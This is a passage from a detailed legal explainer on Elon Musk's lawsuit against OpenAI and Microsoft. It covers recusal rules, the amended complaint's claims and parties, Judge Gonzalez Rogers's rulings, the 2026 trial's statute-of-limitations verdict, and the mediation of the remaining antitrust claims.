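Musk could not have removed Gonzalez Rogers the way he removed Schulman, because federal law requires grounds.

Under 28 U.S.C. section 144, a party can file a sworn statement that the judge is personally biased. The statement must give facts and reasons, and the party's lawyer must certify that it is made in good faith. The judge decides whether the statement is sufficient but must assume that its facts are true, as the Supreme Court held in *Berger v. United States* (1921). Each party can file only one such statement per case.

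Section 455 requires judges to disqualify themselves, whether or not a party asks. A judge must step aside if people could reasonably question her impartiality, or in certain listed situations, such as when she owns even one share in a party. After full disclosure, the parties can waive an objection based only on the appearance of bias, but they cannot waive the listed conflicts. The Supreme Court held in *Liteky v. United States* (1994) that an unfavorable ruling is almost never enough to show bias.

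Judges have withdrawn from several of Musk's cases. Michigan Public's *Texas judge steps aside in Elon Musk's X case against advertisers* (2024) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor withdrew from that case days after NPR drew attention to his investment in Tesla. The timing does not prove that he withdrew because of the investment. *Another Musk Case, Another Judge Recusal* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge withdrew from the OpenAI case in June 2025.

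The closest federal equivalent to California's challenge is the right to decline a magistrate judge, which also requires no reason. But a party who declines one gets a district judge, whom it cannot refuse without grounds. Musk's move to federal court therefore left both sides with less control over who would hear the case.

### The judge's background

Gonzalez Rogers practiced law in San Francisco from 1991 to 2003 and was a state judge in Alameda County from 2008 to 2011, according to her official biography from the Northern District of California. President Barack Obama nominated her to the federal court in May 2011, and the Senate confirmed her that November. Her experience as a state judge was useful for Musk's suit because most of his claims arose under state law.

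In *Epic Games v. Apple*, the maker of the video game Fortnite challenged the 30% fee that Apple charged developers in its App Store. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple had violated California's unfair-competition law in one respect and ordered it to stop. She later held Apple in contempt for disobeying that order, calling its conduct "gross insubordination," as Local News Matters recounted. Musk's August complaint included a claim under the same unfair-competition law.

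At a hearing in February 2025, she nevertheless said that Musk's case was "nothing like" Epic's (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped*). Musk was asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company before trial. She had granted Epic a preliminary injunction in 2020, so she may have been comparing the two requests rather than the lawsuits as a whole.

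## The amended complaint of November 2024 and what became of it

Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission, within 21 days after the other side moves to dismiss it. OpenAI filed its motion on October 8, so that period ended on October 29 unless the parties or the court extended it. Musk filed his amended complaint 16 days later, on November 14, so he probably needed the defendants' written consent or the judge's permission, which judges should "freely give" when justice requires. Consent is more likely, because a judge would almost certainly have let him amend the complaint for the first time so early in the case.

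Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, gave three reasons for filing the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024): OpenAI had begun converting itself into a for-profit company, it was pressing investors not to fund its rivals, and its safety practices had worsened. The press first reported the pressure on investors in October, so Musk could not have included it in his August complaint. The caption has Gonzalez Rogers's initials, so she had the case by November 14. A "verified" complaint is one whose contents a party has sworn to, so it can serve as evidence. Musk relied on this one when he asked for a preliminary injunction on November 29.

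### The new claims and parties

The number of claims rose from 15 to 26. Musk kept 14 of the August claims, dropped the separate claim for a ruling on Microsoft's license, and added 12. Eight of the new claims concern competition, five under federal antitrust law and three under California law. The other four concern OpenAI's duties as a charity. Musk had already pleaded racketeering in August.

Breach of charitable trust was the new claim that mattered most in the end. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk had to show what purpose he had attached to his money, but unlike with his contract claims, he did not have to prove a bargain.

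Musk added his company xAI as a plaintiff because he did not himself compete with OpenAI. xAI's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT, so the company could allege that it had lost investors, recruits and access to computing power. But xAI was a citizen of California, like Altman and Brockman, because its main office was in San Francisco. That ruled out diversity jurisdiction, so most of the state claims now depended on their connection to the federal claims to stay in federal court.

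The other new plaintiff was Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. She and Musk brought derivative claims, in which members of a corporation sue on its behalf when its directors will not. Such plaintiffs normally must have been members when the disputed transactions took place. Musk and Zilis argued that OpenAI's bylaws made its directors members, although its certificate of incorporation says it has no members. Musk had left the board in February 2018, before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm or took money from Microsoft. Zilis was a director from March 2019 to March 2023, so her term covered most of the period he had missed. It also meant she had been on the board during many of the dealings she was now challenging. The complaint describes her as one of a minority of independent directors.

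Musk added Microsoft as a defendant after leaving it out of both earlier complaints. He accused the company of inducing OpenAI to break its promises, helping with the fraud and the breach of duty, profiting from them, and violating antitrust law. Adding Microsoft also removed the objection that a court should not cancel the company's license when it was not a party to the case.

Musk sued Reid Hoffman and Deannah (Dee) Templeton for their roles at both Microsoft and OpenAI, and press accounts sometimes misdescribed them. Entrepreneur's summary listed "key Microsoft executives" among the new plaintiffs, although the article itself correctly called them defendants. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, had been on Microsoft's board since March 2017 but was not a Microsoft executive. He was on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton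 was a Microsoft executive, the vice president of partnerships and operations in its technology and research division. She was Microsoft's nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from November 29, 2023, to July 9, 2024. Musk named Hoffman and Templeton only in the claims for interlocking directorates and unfair competition.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was an involuntary party. Musk and Zilis accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing under section 5233 of the state's Corporations Code, which requires a private plaintiff to include the attorney general in the suit. They had asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff, but he had not agreed, so they named him as a defendant without accusing him of anything.

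### The antitrust theories

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI had admitted investors to its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 only if they agreed not to fund rivals, and that Microsoft was part of the arrangement. They called this a group boycott, in which competitors together cut another off from something it needs. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se, meaning the plaintiff does not have to prove harm to competition. That rule applies only to agreements between companies at the same level of the market. Otherwise a court applies the "rule of reason" and examines the agreement's actual effects on competition.

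Altman denied the allegation in a declaration to the court. He said OpenAI had told certain investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors, and that they could still invest in both OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI argued that such a limit keeps an investor from passing one company's secrets to another. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both called Musk's allegations "conclusory" in motions to dismiss filed in late January 2025.

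On March 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue an injunction on this theory (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The plaintiffs relied mainly on three news articles, which she gave little weight because they were hearsay. She disregarded declarations that xAI had submitted late, and noted that it had not produced a statement from any investor. She also found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott. xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it could hardly show that it needed emergency help. She dismissed Musk's personal claim under section 1 because he had shown no antitrust injury of his own, but let xAI's claim proceed.

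The other main theory rested on section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The ban is meant to keep competitors from sharing sensitive information or coordinating through a common director. Hoffman fit the wording well for the years he sat on both boards, if the companies were then competitors. Microsoft first listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report for the year ending June 2024, after he had left. Templeton was a harder case because she was only an observer, but Musk argued that she had acted as Microsoft's deputy.

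In January 2025 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, filed a statement on the law. They took no position on the facts but argued that section 8 can apply to board observers and that a resignation does not automatically end a claim. This helped Musk on two disputed points, but the judge decided the matter on a different one.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Hoffman and Templeton had both left before anyone sued over their roles, and she found no evidence that either was likely to return. She held that the plaintiffs therefore had no standing, meaning no present or threatened injury that a court could remedy. Under *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a plaintiff must have standing when the suit begins, although under *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), a defendant generally cannot end a case by stopping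 the disputed conduct after that point.

The claim would have faced the same problem in August, since Templeton had left 27 days before Musk filed. She was still an observer when he sued in state court in February, but state courts cannot hear Clayton Act claims. If he had brought this claim in federal court then, he could have relied on *W.T. Grant*, though he would still have had to show that an observer counts as a director.

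Musk's remaining antitrust claims covered attempts to monopolize the market for generative AI, exclusive dealing in computing power, an unapproved merger, and prices below cost. He wrote that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft," and combined their shares to reach nearly 70% of the market. Describing them as one company weakened his conspiracy argument, because a section 1 conspiracy requires separate actors. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. Microsoft did not wholly own OpenAI, so that decision does not defeat the claim.

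### The injunction and the dismissals

Musk also wanted the injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion. Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Like his first suit, the trust claim relied on emails rather than a document setting out conditions. In February 2025, he and other buyers had offered to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion. The judge wrote that this offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

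She nevertheless took the trust claim seriously. If a trust existed, she wrote, using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion would cause significant and irreparable harm. Because the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028, she offered an early trial on that claim and the related contract claims and put most of the others on hold. She also let Musk sue as a donor, citing a modern trend in trust law. This answered, at least for the time being, Dana Brakman Reiser's objection to his first suit.

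The derivative claims failed because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI, even if they once had been. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim in March and the other two derivative claims on May 1, which left Zilis with no claims. Bonta had asked to be dismissed, but his motion was moot because the self-dealing claim was the only one that involved him.

The May ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), also rejected the express contract claim, because the emails did not amount to a contract stated in words. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk try to prove a contract implied by conduct, and she kept the fraud claims against Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit. She dismissed several claims against OpenAI's affiliates because Musk had described them as mere extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent cannot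 interfere with its own principal's contract.

The false-advertising claims mostly failed too. Tushnet (2025) pointed out in *court holds Elon Musk couldn’t be deceived by statements he coauthored* that Musk had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. The judge dismissed only Musk's part of the federal advertising claim and left xAI's pending, although Tushnet wrote that the federal claims had failed.

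She dismissed the racketeering claims because developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not crimes, and Musk had not explained how the defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of crimes. She let him try again, and his *Second Amended Complaint*, filed on May 22, changed little apart from the claims she had allowed him to rewrite. On August 12 she found that he had still not added the missing detail, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025). The American Bazaar quoted her ruling that he could not amend the claims again. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that she dismissed three claims for good, two of them for racketeering. The third must have been the good-faith claim, the only other one she had let him rewrite. She also allowed OpenAI to proceed with counterclaims over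 Musk's public attacks and his offer to buy the company.

| Status after August 12, 2025 | Claims, with their numbers in the amended complaint |
|---|---|
| Going forward | Implied contract (2), unjust enrichment (4), interference with contract, against Microsoft only (5), constructive fraud (6), fraud (7), breach of charitable trust (20), aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty to Musk, against Microsoft only (21) |
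| Dismissed | Express contract (1), good faith (3), aiding and abetting fraud (8), interlocking directorates (16), California false advertising (19), the three derivative claims (22–24), racketeering (25, 26) |
| On hold | Sherman Act (9, 10), California antitrust and pricing laws (11, 12, 14), other Clayton Act claims (13, 15), unfair competition (17), federal false advertising, by xAI only (18) |

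### The trial and the time limit

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's and Microsoft's final requests to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On April 24, three days before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims to simplify the case, which left two of the 26 claims for trial (Fortune, 2026). The main issue was whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust with Microsoft's help. Musk sought up to $150 billion for charity and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026).

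The trial concerned state law, but five of the nine claims on hold arose under federal law, four under antitrust statutes and one under the Lanham Act. Those five claims gave the judge supplemental jurisdiction over the state claims. Musk could not safely have deleted them to simplify the case further, because the Supreme Court held in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025) that a federal court loses supplemental jurisdiction when a plaintiff amends a complaint to remove its federal claims.

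On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision legally belonged to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the one against OpenAI, according to Local News Matters. The finding did not settle whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it.

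OpenAI had tried the same defense a year earlier, arguing that Altman's 2019 email about the for-profit arm had started a three-year limit on the fraud claim. In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss the claim on that basis because the email was not about the nonprofit itself, which the alleged promises mainly concerned. What Musk knew, and when, therefore remained an open question until trial.

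The trust claim first appeared in November 2024, but under Rule 15 a new claim generally takes the date of the original complaint if it concerns the same events. This one did, so against OpenAI it should count as filed on August 5, 2024. The claim against Microsoft probably dates from November 14, because a plaintiff can usually backdate a claim against a new defendant only if he left that defendant out by mistake, and Musk had known about Microsoft's role from the beginning.

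If a three-year limit also applied to the trust claim, Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 5, 2021. (California's limits vary by type of claim, so the jury may have used other dates.) Counting from the February 2024 filing instead would have moved the cut-off back 158 days, to about March 1, 2021. That would have saved the claim only if Musk first had reason to know of the breach between March and early August 2021.

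That seems unlikely. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019 and licensed its technology to Microsoft in September 2020, and Musk wrote on Twitter that month that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. All of this came before both cut-offs. The events he emphasized most in his first complaint, such as the release of GPT-4, came after both, in 2023. The creation of OpenAI's startup fund, which the complaint dates to July 2021, falls in the window between them, but Musk used the fund mainly as an example of Altman's self-dealing. With a limit of two or four years, the window would still be about five months long, but none of these events would fall within it.

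Musk also had no right to use the February filing date of his state suit, because he had withdrawn it. California courts sometimes pause a time limit while a plaintiff pursues a dispute in another forum, if the defendant had notice and the plaintiff acted reasonably and in good faith. The state suit lasted 103 days, so a pause could have moved the cut-off no earlier than late April 2021. His unexplained withdrawal the day before a hearing would have made it harder to argue that he had acted reasonably.

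### The remaining claims

Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he was preparing the appeal, but the antitrust part of the case was still unresolved, according to SFist (2026). A party generally cannot appeal until the court has entered final judgment on every claim, but under Rule 54(b) a judge can enter judgment on some claims earlier if she finds no good reason to wait.

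Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, as mediator (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, July 1, 2026). The talks were to cover the antitrust claims, any counterclaims, and every other claim that had not reached final judgment. A mediator cannot impose a result, so any claims the parties do not settle will go back to Gonzalez Rogers.
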